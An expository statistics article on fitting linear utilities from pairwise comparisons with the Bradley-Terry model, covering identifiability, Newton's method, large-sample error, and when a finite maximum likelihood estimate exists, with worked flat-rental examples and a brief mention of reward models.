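# Maximum likelihood estimation of linear utilities from pairwise comparisons: error bounds under the Bradley-Terry model

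## What do pairwise comparisons reveal about a linear utility?

In a pairwise comparison, a person chooses which of two options they prefer. Researchers use these choices to estimate utilities, numbers that express how much the person values each option. When an option's utility is a weighted sum of its known features, the task is to estimate the weights. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Market researchers apply it to products, and transport planners apply it to journeys. AI developers use a version of it to train reward models, which score a language model's responses during training.

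### Options, features and utility

Suppose a person looking for a flat cares about the monthly rent and the commute. Flat A costs €900 and is 40 minutes from work. Flat B costs €1,100 and is 20 minutes away. With rent in hundreds of euros and commute in units of ten minutes, A becomes the vector (9, 4) and B the vector (11, 2). The feature map φ turns each option into a vector of d known numbers, and here d is 2. The utility vector θ describes the person's tastes, with one unknown weight per feature. The utility of an option is the weighted sum θᵀφ(option), and θ* is the true value of θ.

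Suppose θ* is (−0.4, −0.6), so that an extra €100 of rent lowers utility by 0.4 and an extra ten minutes lowers it by 0.6. Flat A then has utility −6.0 and flat B has utility −5.6, so B is better for this person by 0.4.

A linear utility is linear in its weights, but not necessarily in the raw attributes. The feature map can include the logarithm of the rent, or the product of rent and commute. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, give the example of splitting an attribute into bands, each with its own weight, which lets a linear model approximate a curved utility.

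People do not always choose the option with the higher utility, and the same person may answer the same question differently on two occasions. The Bradley-Terry model handles this with a single assumption: the log-odds of preferring the first option equal the difference in utility. With x = φ(A) − φ(B) for the feature difference,

log [ P(A preferred) / P(B preferred) ] = θ*ᵀφ(A) − θ*ᵀφ(B) = θ*ᵀx,

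or equivalently P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ*ᵀx)). For the two flats x is (−2, 2), the log-odds are −0.4, and the person picks A about 40% of the time. A utility gap of 1 would give the better option a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 more than 99%.

The formula depends on the options only through x. Comparing a flat at €1,500 and 50 minutes with one at €1,700 and 30 minutes gives the same feature difference as comparing A with B, so the person again picks the cheaper flat 40% of the time. For n comparisons, an analyst therefore needs only the vectors x₁, …, xₙ and the n answers. The theory usually assumes that the pairs are fixed in advance and that the answers are independent of one another.

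It also needs limits on size. Let every feature vector have length at most L and every allowed θ have length at most B. A feature difference then has length at most 2L, so no log-odds can exceed 2LB in absolute value. The log-odds bound R is the largest absolute log-odds that any allowed θ produces on the compared pairs, and it can be far below 2LB. Notation varies between papers. Li and Xu cap the log-odds at log B, so their B is e^R in the notation used here.

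### Where the logistic formula comes from

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who devised it in the 1920s to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. In its original form, each option i has a positive strength πᵢ and beats option j with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). Writing each strength as e raised to the option's utility gives the logistic formula above.

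In 1959, the psychologist Duncan Luce gave the Bradley-Terry model an axiomatic basis. Under his choice axiom, removing options from a menu doesn't change the relative chances of picking the ones that remain. So if a person picks i from the full menu with probability p(i), they pick i from a menu of only i and j with probability p(i)/(p(i) + p(j)). This is the Bradley-Terry formula with p(i) as the strength of i.

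A third derivation starts from noise. Each time a person sees an option, they perceive its utility plus a random term, and they choose whichever option looks better at that moment. Louis Thurstone proposed this in 1927 with normally distributed noise, which leads to a slightly different curve; in practice, Hamilton and colleagues note, the two fitted models are usually very similar. The economist Daniel McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, reports the exact condition for Luce's formula: independent, identically distributed noise produces it if and only if the probability of a noise term below t is exp(−e^(−t)). He called this distribution Weibull; the usual name today is Gumbel. For two options the calculation is short. The perceived utility of option i falls below t with probability exp(−πᵢe^(−t)), so

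P(i beats j) = ∫ exp(−πⱼe^(−t)) · πᵢe^(−t) exp(−πᵢe^(−t)) dt = πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ),

because the integrand is πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ) times the density of a single Gumbel variable with strength πᵢ + πⱼ. If people only ever see pairs, a weaker condition is enough: the difference between two noise terms must follow a logistic distribution.

Luce's axiom has a well-known weakness, which McFadden illustrates with a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour. A person who is indifferent between the pony and either bicycle should still choose the pony about half the time when all three are available, but the axiom implies one third. The problem doesn't arise in pairwise comparisons, because every pair in this example is an even split, which the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly.

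The model requires the odds from pairwise comparisons to multiply. If a person prefers A to B at odds of 2 to 1 and B to C at 3 to 1, they must prefer A to C at 6 to 1. Real answers can violate this, so the assumption can be tested. It also lets an analyst predict the result of a comparison that nobody has made.

### Who uses the model

In market research, the options are products, the features are attributes such as price and size, and the entries of θ are called part-worths. In travel surveys, the options are modes of transport, and respondents often choose among more than two at once. McFadden tested his version on San Francisco's Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) rail system before it opened. He recalls in Access Magazine that the official forecast gave BART about 15% of all work trips, while his survey-based model predicted 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. He adds that his forecast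 was partly right for the wrong reasons, because the model overestimated both bus use and people's willingness to walk to a station. An accurate prediction of overall shares is therefore weak evidence that the individual weights are correct.

For language models, an option is a response to a given prompt, and human raters say which of two responses they prefer. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, write the reward of a response as θᵀφ(prompt, response). The feature map φ is usually a pre-trained network without its last layer, and θ acts as a new last layer. Their analysis holds φ fixed, although developers can also train it along with θ, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, contains a small example with 50 responses, eight features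 per response and 200 comparisons, 10% of them with noisy labels, in which the fitted utilities correlate with the true ones. According to the slides, production data sets contain 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons or more.

### What the answers cannot settle

Adding 100 to the utility of every flat leaves the differences between flats unchanged, so it doesn't affect any answers. Unless "rent neither" is one of the options, comparisons can show which flat a person prefers but not whether either is worth renting. Comparisons also can't determine the weight of a feature that never differs within a pair. If all the flats are in one city, for example, the entry for the city is zero in every x, so any weight fits the data equally well. Reward models have a similar problem when raters only compare responses to the same prompt. Any feature that depends only on the prompt cancels, so the data don't constrain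 how the level of reward varies from one prompt to another.

Comparisons can also fail to determine the weights, less obviously, when features do differ but always in the same proportion. Suppose every question trades €100 of rent against ten minutes of commute, so that each x is a multiple of (−1, 1). Adding the same number to both weights then leaves θᵀx unchanged on every pair. The true vector (−0.4, −0.6) therefore gives exactly the same answer probabilities as (0.1, −0.1), which describes a person who prefers higher rent. If two flats have equal commutes but differ by €100 in rent, the first vector gives the more expensive flat a 40% chance of being chosen and the second gives it 52%.

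An analyst can always force a unique answer by convention. Li and Xu show that projecting θ* onto the span of the compared feature differences gives a single representative with the same probabilities on every compared pair. In the example that projection is (0.1, −0.1), the tenant who likes paying rent. The convention makes the estimation problem well posed and supplies no information about the missing direction. (A rank test on the feature differences detects such directions in general.)

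Pairwise comparisons also don't determine the scale of utility. If the noise has spread σ, the log-odds are θᵀx/σ, and doubling both θ and σ leaves them unchanged. Analysts usually set σ to 1, which makes the noise the unit of measurement. As SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure* explains, the weights then express the effect of each feature relative to the variation that the features leave unexplained. A second flat-hunter with weights (−0.8, −1.2) may care twice as much about rent and commuting as the first, or may answer with half as much noise. The choice of scale doesn't affect ratios of weights, so for both people ten minutes of commute are worth 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 units of rent, or €150 a month.

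Noise is also why comparisons carry information about strength of preference. Without noise, a person would always choose the better flat, and the answers would reveal only the order of the options. With noise, we can infer that a flat chosen over its rival 60% of the time is closer to it in utility than one chosen 90% of the time. But with too much noise, every answer is close to a coin toss and carries little information.

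### The sample covariance and its seminorm

Since some errors in θ have no effect on any answer, the ordinary distance between an estimate and θ* is a poor first measure of accuracy. A better one weights each direction by how much the compared pairs differ along it. Define the sample covariance

Σ = (x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ)/n

and, for any vector v, the Σ-seminorm ‖v‖_Σ = √(vᵀΣv). It is a seminorm and not a norm because it can be zero for a vector that is not zero. No mean is subtracted in Σ, so "covariance" is a slightly loose name, but swapping the two options in a pair flips the sign of x and leaves xxᵀ as it was. Σ depends on the questions alone, and an analyst can compute it before anyone has answered.

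For an estimate θ̂, substituting the definition of Σ gives

‖θ̂ − θ*‖²_Σ = (1/n) [ (θ̂ᵀx₁ − θ*ᵀx₁)² + … + (θ̂ᵀxₙ − θ*ᵀxₙ)² ].

For each compared pair i, θ̂ᵀxᵢ is the predicted log-odds and θ*ᵀxᵢ is the true log-odds. The Σ-seminorm of the error θ̂ − θ* is therefore the root-mean-square error in predicted log-odds over these pairs. All the error bounds that follow rely on this interpretation.

Suppose three comparisons have feature differences (−1, 1), (−2, 2) and (−3, 3). The estimate (0.1, −0.1), which has the wrong sign on rent, has an error of (0.5, 0.5), with ordinary length 0.71 and Σ-seminorm zero. The estimate (−0.5, −0.6) is much closer to the truth, with an error of length 0.1, but it misses the three log-odds by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so its error has a Σ-seminorm of about 0.22. If we add a fourth comparison, between flats of equal rent whose commutes differ by 20 minutes, the first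 estimate misses the new log-odds by 1, and the Σ-seminorm of its error rises from zero to 0.5.

An error in log-odds changes a predicted probability by at most a quarter as much, because the logistic curve is steepest at even odds, where its slope is 1/4. An error of 0.22 in log-odds therefore shifts the probability by at most 5.5 percentage points, and by much less when the outcome is nearly certain. The Σ-seminorm also doesn't depend on the units of the features. Recording rent in euros instead of hundreds of euros divides its weight by 100 and changes the ordinary length of the error, but it leaves every log-odds, and therefore the Σ-seminorm, the same.

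*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) calls the Σ-seminorm a natural metric for this problem and links it to the risk in predicting a new comparison. The link is direct if the new comparison comes from the same mix of pairs as the old ones. A small error in the Σ-seminorm guarantees little about predictions for a pair unlike any in the data.

Shah and colleagues work with the classical ranking model, which is the special case where options have no features beyond their identity. Give option i the unit vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Then d is the number of options, θ is a list of their scores, and each x has one entry of 1, one of −1 and zeros otherwise. Multiplying out the definition gives

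‖v‖²_Σ = sum over pairs {i, j} of (share of comparisons between i and j) · (vᵢ − vⱼ)².

This Σ is the Laplacian of the comparison graph, whose nodes are the options and whose edges join options that someone has compared. Adding a constant to all scores leaves the right-hand side unchanged, which is the first ambiguity again. If the graph splits into two groups with no comparison between them, adding a constant to the scores in just one group also leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so Shah and colleagues require the graph to be connected and the scores to sum to zero. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how public rankings of language models often use this version. The options are the models, and each comparison is between two models' responses to the same prompt.

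Because options share feature weights, comparisons can determine a linear utility even when the comparison graph is not connected. In an example from Li and Xu, one question compares options with features (0, 0) and (1, 1), and another compares (0, 1) with (1, 0). The two pairs have no option in common, but their feature differences are linearly independent, so the answer probabilities determine both weights. The same weights can also be used to predict the utility of a flat that has just come on the market, whereas a ranking model has no score for it until someone has compared it with another flat.

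## How does maximum likelihood fit the utility vector?

Let yᵢ be 1 if the person chose the first option in comparison i and 0 if they chose the second. The model's probability that yᵢ = 1 is pᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−θᵀxᵢ)). Because the answers are independent, their joint probability as a function of θ is the product of pᵢ for each comparison with yᵢ = 1 and 1 − pᵢ for each with yᵢ = 0.

### The loss and its gradient

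Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Since log pᵢ = θᵀxᵢ − log(1 + e^(θᵀxᵢ)) and log(1 − pᵢ) = −log(1 + e^(θᵀxᵢ)), the negative log-likelihood per comparison is

ℓ(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ log(1 + e^(θᵀxᵢ)) − yᵢθᵀxᵢ ].

The maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), written θ̂, minimises this loss. Setting θ = 0 gives every answer probability 1/2 and a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69 whatever the data, so the minimum is at most log 2. Zhu and colleagues minimise only over vectors of length at most B, whereas Li and Xu allow any θ. The two estimates are the same whenever the unrestricted one has length at most B. The calculations below use the unrestricted estimate.

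The derivative of log(1 + e^t) is e^t/(1 + e^t), which is the predicted probability at log-odds t. The gradient is therefore

∇ℓ(θ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢ.

Each comparison adds (yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢ to the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to θ, where yᵢ is the answer, pᵢ is its predicted probability and xᵢ is the feature difference. If a person picks a flat that had a 10% predicted chance of being picked, the comparison adds 0.9xᵢ, compared with only 0.1xᵢ if the predicted chance was 90%.

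This is the loss of logistic regression with predictors xᵢ and response yᵢ, so any statistics package can fit it. The analyst must switch off the intercept, which most packages include by default. Swapping the two options in a pair turns x into −x, y into 1 − y and p into 1 − p. This leaves (y − p)x unchanged, so the order of the options doesn't matter. An intercept breaks this symmetry by adding a constant to the log-odds of whichever option comes first. The problem is worst when the file lists the chosen option first in every row, a common format for language-model preference data. Every y is then 1, and the intercept can fit all the answers by growing without limit, whatever θ is.

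Position sometimes matters, as with home advantage in sport. Yan (2025), in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*, encodes home advantage as a feature difference of +1 when the first team plays at home and −1 when the second does, which keeps the symmetry.

### Why the problem is convex

The derivative of pᵢ with respect to the log-odds is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so differentiating again gives the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives:

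∇²ℓ(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ.

The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the variance of an answer that equals 1 with probability pᵢ. For any direction v,

vᵀ∇²ℓ(θ)v = (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(vᵀxᵢ)² ≥ 0.

The loss is therefore convex, so every local minimum is global. The curvature along v is zero only if vᵀxᵢ = 0 for every comparison, which is the condition ‖v‖_Σ = 0. If only v = 0 satisfies this, the loss has at most one minimiser. Otherwise there can be infinitely many, all giving the same predicted probabilities for the compared pairs. A minimum may not exist, because for some sets of answers the loss keeps falling as θ grows.

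The Hessian is the sample covariance Σ with each comparison weighted by the variance of its answer. That variance is at most 1/4. If the log-odds stay within R, it is at least γ = 1/(2 + e^R + e^(−R)), the curvature constant, so

γ‖v‖²_Σ ≤ vᵀ∇²ℓ(θ)v ≤ ¼‖v‖²_Σ.

The variance of a comparison's outcome falls from 0.25 at even odds to 0.105 at log-odds of 2 and 0.0066 at log-odds of 5. When the feature differences have equal length, about 38 comparisons at log-odds of 5 add as much curvature to the log-likelihood as one at even odds.

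### What the fitted model matches

At a minimum the gradient is zero, which means

Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ = Σᵢ pᵢ(θ̂)xᵢ.

This is one equation per feature. If we add the features of the second option in each pair to both sides, the left side becomes the feature totals of the options the person chose, and the right side the totals the fitted model predicts. For example, if rent is a feature, the total rent of the chosen flats must equal the total the model predicts. In the ranking model, where each option has its own score, the equations set every option's expected number of wins equal to its actual number, as *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes.

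For a fixed set of questions, the loss depends on the answers only through the d-dimensional vector Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, so the estimate does too.

### A worked example

Suppose a person compares flats that differ only in whether they have a balcony and in monthly rent, measured in hundreds of euros. In 100 comparisons the rents are equal and only the first flat has a balcony, so x = (1, 0). The person picks the first flat 73 times. In another 100 comparisons, neither flat has a balcony and the first costs €100 more, so x = (0, 1). The person picks the first flat 38 times.

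Each weight affects only one group, so the two equations can be solved separately. The first is 100p = 73, so the balcony weight is the observed log-odds, log(73/27) ≈ 0.99. Likewise, the rent weight is log(38/62) ≈ −0.49. The ratio of the weights implies that the balcony is worth about €203 a month.

Now add 100 comparisons in which the first flat has a balcony and also costs €100 more, so x = (1, 1). The earlier weights predict log-odds of 0.51, or about 62 wins. Suppose the person picks the first flat 70 times. Both weights affect the new group, so the equations no longer separate:

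100p(1,0) + 100p(1,1) = 73 + 70 = 143

100p(0,1) + 100p(1,1) = 38 + 70 = 108

In this small case they reduce to a cubic equation. In general there is no formula for the solution, so software finds it by iteration.

### Newton's method

Newton's method replaces the loss near the current θ with its second-order Taylor approximation and jumps to the minimum of that approximation. Each iteration has four steps:

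1. Compute every pᵢ from the current θ.
2. Compute the gradient g and the Hessian H.
3. Solve the d linear equations HΔ = −g for the change Δ.
4. Replace θ with θ + Δ, and stop once Δ is negligible.

*Introduction to logistic regression* (2020) recommends starting at θ = 0, where every probability is 1/2. In the example, the model then predicts 50 wins per group, or totals of 100 and 100 against the observed 143 and 108. The shortfalls are 43 and 8. Every answer has variance 1/4, so after multiplying both sides by n the equations for Δ are

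50Δ₁ + 25Δ₂ = 43

25Δ₁ + 50Δ₂ = 8

with solution Δ = (1.04, −0.36). At this new θ the variances are 0.193, 0.242 and 0.223, and the shortfalls have dropped to 2.74 and 0.53. The second step solves

41.6Δ₁ + 22.3Δ₂ = 2.74

22.3Δ₁ + 46.5Δ₂ = 0.53

which gives Δ ≈ (0.080, −0.027). The result is within 0.002 of the exact solution in both weights.

| | Balcony weight | Rent weight | Wins, x = (1, 0) | Wins, x = (0, 1) | Wins, x = (1, 1) |
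|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After one step | 1.040 | −0.360 | 73.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| After two steps | 1.120 | −0.387 | 75.4 | 40.4 | 67.6 |
| Exact solution | 1.122 | −0.388 | 75.4 | 40.4 | 67.6 |
| Observed | | | 73 | 38 | 70 |

The fitted model matches the totals 143 and 108, but its prediction for each group is off by 2.4 wins. Chance could easily explain an error of that size, since the count in each group has a standard deviation of more than 4. If the person had picked the first flat 83, 48 and 60 times, the totals and the estimate would have been the same, but the predictions would have been off by 7.6 wins per group, which is hard to explain by chance. An analyst therefore can't tell from the estimate alone whether the model fits, and has to compare predicted and observed wins in each group.

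Each Newton step is also a weighted least-squares regression with response θᵀxᵢ + (yᵢ − pᵢ)/(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) and weights pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Both are recomputed at each step from the current θ, so the method is called "iteratively reweighted least squares". According to *Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression* (2025), four iterations are usually enough. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which ranks language-model agents by their results in games, starts from zero and stops when no score would change by more than 10⁻⁶. Its loss includes a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a finite answer.

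Newton's method can diverge from a poor starting point. With only the 73 wins out of 100, it goes from 0 to 0.92 and then to 0.993, close to the solution of 0.995. From a start of 3, it jumps to −1.9, then 3.5, then −5.0, and continues to diverge. The loss is nearly straight at log-odds of 3, so the minimum of the quadratic approximation is much too far away. The usual remedy is to halve the step until the loss falls.

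### When there are many weights

Each Newton iteration takes on the order of nd² arithmetic operations to build the Hessian and d³ to solve the equations. If a reward model has fixed features and a last layer of 4,096 weights, the Hessian has about 17 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle. If developers instead train all the weights of a network with a billion parameters, the Hessian has 10¹⁸ entries. The loss is also generally not convex in that case, because the features depend on the parameters.

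Gradient descent doesn't need the Hessian. It repeats θ ← θ − η∇ℓ(θ) with a step size η, and each step takes on the order of nd operations. Because an answer's variance is at most 1/4, the gradient changes at a rate of at most a quarter of the largest eigenvalue of Σ. The textbook demo *Logistic regression* gives an equivalent bound. With a step size of 4 divided by that eigenvalue, no step increases ℓ.

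In the three-group example the largest eigenvalue is 1, so η can be 4. The first step gives (0.57, 0.11), where the rent weight has the wrong sign. This happens because the balcony-and-rent group raises both weights and gradient descent, unlike Newton's method, doesn't correct for the overlap. Gradient descent takes about 20 steps to get as close to the solution as Newton's method gets in two. It is slowest in directions where Σ is small, so the weights that the questions cover worst converge last.

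With very large data sets, developers update θ after each comparison or small batch. For a single comparison the update is θ ← θ + η(y − p)x. In the ranking model this is the Elo rating system used in chess, as Stanford's slides point out. With a fixed step size the ratings keep fluctuating, and they converge to the MLE only if the steps shrink at a suitable rate. The slides recommend Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight, as the default for preference learning. For plain ranking, some simple methods need neither a Hessian nor a step size. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) proves that one of them, which repeatedly recalculates each option's strength from its wins and losses, converges to the MLE.

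### How accurate is the estimate in large samples?

The Fisher information is the expected Hessian of the loss at the true utility vector:

I(θ*) = (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ, with each pᵢ computed at θ*.

The Hessian doesn't depend on the answers, so taking its expectation doesn't change it. At θ*, each yᵢ − pᵢ has mean zero and variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so the gradient ∇ℓ(θ*) has mean zero, and its covariance is the same matrix divided by n, I(θ*)/n.

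This leads to the classical result. The gradient is zero at θ̂, and if θ̂ is close to θ*, a first-order expansion gives

0 = ∇ℓ(θ̂) ≈ ∇ℓ(θ*) + I(θ*)(θ̂ − θ*), so θ̂ − θ* ≈ −I(θ*)⁻¹∇ℓ(θ*).

The gradient is an average of many independent terms, so by the central limit theorem it is approximately normal. Its covariance is I(θ*)/n, and multiplying this on both sides by I(θ*)⁻¹ gives I(θ*)⁻¹/n. In large samples, the error θ̂ − θ* is therefore approximately normal with mean zero and covariance I(θ*)⁻¹/n. This result holds only if d stays fixed as n grows and the information matrix does not approach singularity.

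In practice, θ̂ replaces θ*, and the standard errors are the square roots of the diagonal entries of I(θ̂)⁻¹/n. With the first two groups of flats, the standard error is 1/√(100 × 0.73 × 0.27) ≈ 0.23 for the balcony weight and 1/√(100 × 0.38 × 0.62) ≈ 0.21 for the rent weight. The 95% intervals are 0.55 to 1.44 for the balcony weight and −0.89 to −0.09 for the rent weight. Adding the third group reduces the standard errors to 0.18 and 0.17. It also gives the two estimation errors a correlation of about −0.5, because the new answers depend on the sum of the weights.

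The balcony's value in euros is still quite uncertain. Adding the third group raises the estimate from €203 to €289 a month, but the same approximation gives these figures standard errors of about €97 and €110.

The classical result doesn't specify how large n must be. Suppose the person had answered only ten balcony questions, with a 73% chance of choosing the balcony each time. The formula gives a smooth bell curve with a standard error of 0.71. But ten answers allow only eleven possible estimates, and about 4% of the time the person would choose the balcony every time, making the estimate infinite. The MLE is also biased, and Li and Xu give a formula for the bias. For a single log-odds, the bias is (2p − 1)/(2np(1 − p)), which moves the estimate away from zero. That is 0.12 with ten answers and 0.012 with a hundred, both small compared with the standard error.

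With many weights, the approximation can need far more data. Li and Xu ran 3,000 simulations with 50 weights at each sample size, in a deliberately difficult setting. The pool of candidate questions covered one direction only about a fiftieth as much as the others, and θ* lay almost entirely along that direction. Below about 150 comparisons, most simulated data sets had no finite estimate. The typical error of the finite estimates came close to the value predicted by the Fisher information only once there were about 1,650 comparisons, or 33 per weight.

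The theory changes if the number of weights grows with the data. Yan cites a 1988 result by Stephen Portnoy, who proved that the estimates are approximately normal for a related class of models when d²/n tends to zero. A league in which every pair of teams plays a bounded number of games doesn't meet this condition, because each team adds a weight and n grows only as fast as d². For this case Yan proves that the estimated weights of shared features, such as home advantage, are still approximately normal, but their distribution is centred away from the true value by an amount comparable to the standard error. A confidence interval for home advantage therefore needs a bias correction, however many teams there are.

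## When does a unique, finite estimate exist?

Maximum likelihood can fail to give a unique, finite estimate in two ways. The questions may leave some combination of weights undetermined, so that many utility vectors fit equally well. The answers may also all point the same way along some direction, so that the loss keeps falling as θ grows in that direction and no finite vector minimises it. An analyst can check for the first problem before collecting any answers, but the second depends on what people choose.

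### Do the questions determine the weights?

The weights are identifiable if different weights give different answer probabilities on the pairs asked. This holds exactly when Σ is invertible. Li and Xu restate the condition using a matrix with one row per option. If the comparison graph has K connected components, the matrix has K columns that mark which component the option belongs to and d columns that hold its features. The weights are identifiable if and only if this matrix has rank d + K.

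People only compare options in the same group, so v has no effect on the answers when vᵀφ is constant within each group. In that case, a combination of the feature columns equals a combination of the group columns. Full rank rules this out unless v is zero.

For the earlier example with four options and two questions, the matrix is

| Option | Group 1 | Group 2 | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
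| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Its rank is 4, which equals d + K, so the two questions determine both weights even though no comparison links the groups. If the second question compared (0, 1) with (1, 2) instead, its feature difference would be (1, 1) up to sign, the same as the first question's. The rank would drop to 3, and the answers would determine only the sum of the weights.

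A connected group of k options supplies at most k − 1 independent feature differences, however often the same pairs are compared, so m options in K groups supply at most m − K. A ranking model has m − 1 free scores once the analyst fixes their sum, so it needs K = 1, which means a connected graph. A linear utility with d weights can have a unique estimate with more than one group if the comparisons supply d independent differences, which requires d ≤ m − K.

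### When every answer points the same way

Suppose we add a third feature, a garden, to the example with 100 balcony questions and 100 rent questions. We ask one further question, which compares two flats that differ only in that the first has a garden. The weights are now identifiable, because the three kinds of feature difference are linearly independent. If the person picks the flat with the garden, the garden weight w appears in only one term of the loss, log(1 + e^(−w)), which is 0.31 at w = 1, 0.049 at w = 3 and 0.007 at w = 5. This term keeps falling as w increases, so no finite w minimises the loss. If the person picks the other flat, the loss keeps falling as w decreases, so neither answer to a single garden question gives a finite estimate.

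Albert and Anderson (1984) found the general condition in *On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models*. Let zᵢ be the features of the chosen option minus those of the rejected one, so that the loss is the average of log(1 + e^(−θᵀzᵢ)). The data are completely separated if some v has vᵀzᵢ > 0 for every comparison. They are quasi-completely separated if no such v exists but some v has vᵀzᵢ ≥ 0 for every comparison, with strict inequality at least once. The garden example is quasi-completely separated, since v = (0, 0, 1) gives vᵀzᵢ = 0 on 200 comparisons and 1 on the last. Otherwise the data overlap, meaning that any v with vᵀzᵢ > 0 for some comparison has vᵀzᵢ < 0 for another. When Σ is invertible, a finite MLE exists if and only if the data overlap.

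To prove this, first suppose some nonzero v has vᵀzᵢ ≥ 0 for every comparison. Moving from any θ to θ + v then raises no term of the loss. It lowers at least one, because Σ is invertible and so vᵀzᵢ can't be zero for every comparison. So no θ is a minimiser. Now suppose the data overlap, so no such v exists. For every direction v of length 1, some answer has vᵀzᵢ < 0, and its term is at least t|vᵀzᵢ| when θ = tv. Let a be the smallest value, over all directions, of the largest such |vᵀzᵢ|. Then a is positive, and the loss at θ is at least a‖θ‖/n. The loss at θ = 0 is log 2, so any minimiser must have length at most n log 2/a. The loss is continuous, so it has a minimum on the closed ball of that radius, and strict convexity makes the minimiser unique.

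Complete separation means that some utility vector could explain every answer without any noise. A perfectly consistent person therefore has no finite estimate. The weights measure tastes relative to noise, and if the data show no noise, that ratio has no upper limit. The answers still carry information about the direction of θ, but not about its length.

Separation is hard to spot by eye when there are many features. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, test for it with a linear program that chooses v to maximise the sum of the vᵀzᵢ, subject to vᵀzᵢ ≥ 0 for every i and every entry of v being between −1 and 1. If Σ is invertible, the maximum is zero when the data overlap and positive otherwise.

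An analyst who skips the test may get a finite number even when no finite estimate exists. For the garden weight, a Newton step from w has size 1 + e^(−w), so the estimate rises by about 1 per iteration, reaching 11.2 after ten steps and 21.2 after twenty. The reported weight depends on the software's iteration limit. The usual warning sign is a huge standard error, about 270 after ten steps. Gradient descent has the same problem, but its estimate grows more slowly, so the output can look plausible.

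Asking more questions about the garden reduces the risk. If the person picks the garden with probability p each time, k questions all get the same answer with probability pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ. Getting this probability below 5% takes 10 questions when the true log-odds are 1, 62 when they are 3, and about 450 when they are 5. For large log-odds R, the number is roughly 3e^R, because the analyst needs at least one answer against the garden and such answers are rare.

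### Ford's condition for rankings

In the ranking model, the linear program is replaced by a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison. Lester Ford Jr. proved in 1957 that a unique, finite estimate exists if and only if one can follow arrows from any option to any other. Equivalently, however one splits the options into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) still uses Ford's condition as the standard criterion, and *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) also credits it to Zermelo.

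The condition follows from Albert and Anderson's. A separating v is a list of scores, not all equal, in which no winner scores below the option it beat. Scores therefore never rise along an arrow from winner to loser, so all options on a loop of arrows have equal scores. If every pair of options lies on a loop, all the scores are equal and no separating v exists. Otherwise, some group of options has never lost to the rest, and raising that group's scores separates the data.

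Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, while D and E have each lost once to A and played nobody else. The scores of D and E go to minus infinity, and the fitted probability that B beats D is 1, though they have never met. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* gives the rule that the fitted probability for two items lies strictly between 0 and 1 if paths of wins run both ways between them, equals 1 or 0 if a path runs only one way, and is arbitrary if there is no path. The fitted probability that D beats E is therefore arbitrary. One win each for D and E over any of the other three would make all the scores finite.

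With shared weights, Ford's condition is sufficient (provided Σ is invertible) but no longer necessary. Suppose four flats are described only by their rent and split into two pairs, and in each pair one flat costs €100 more than the other. A person picks the cheaper flat in one pair and the dearer flat in the other. A ranking model, which gives each flat its own score, has no finite estimate because two flats have never lost and two have never won. The linear model has only one weight, and the two answers support opposite signs for it equally, so its estimate is zero.

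### How many comparisons are enough?

None of these conditions tells an analyst in advance how many answers to collect. For that, we need assumptions about the questions.

In the simplest case, the features are Gaussian and θ* = 0, so each answer is a fair coin toss. Thomas Cover showed in the 1960s that the threshold in this case is two comparisons per weight. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada, 2024) discusses an exact formula by James Wendel. For n comparisons and d weights, the probability of separation equals the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in n − 1 fair coin tosses, which is exactly one half at n = 2d. With 50 weights, a finite estimate exists about 1% of the time at 80 comparisons, 50% at 100 and 97% at 120.

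Candès and Sur extended the result to answers that depend on the features. They let n and d grow together at a fixed ratio and hold the standard deviation s of the log-odds constant. The probability that the MLE exists then jumps from 0 to 1 as d/n falls below

h(s) = min over t of E[ max(tV − Z, 0)² ],

where Z is a standard normal variable and V is another one multiplied by +1 or −1 according to the answer. Without any signal h is 1/2, which is Cover's result. As s increases, h falls towards zero. Evaluating the formula numerically gives a threshold of about 2.9 comparisons per weight for s = 2 and about 5.4 for s = 5. The correlations between features don't matter, because an invertible linear change of features preserves separation.

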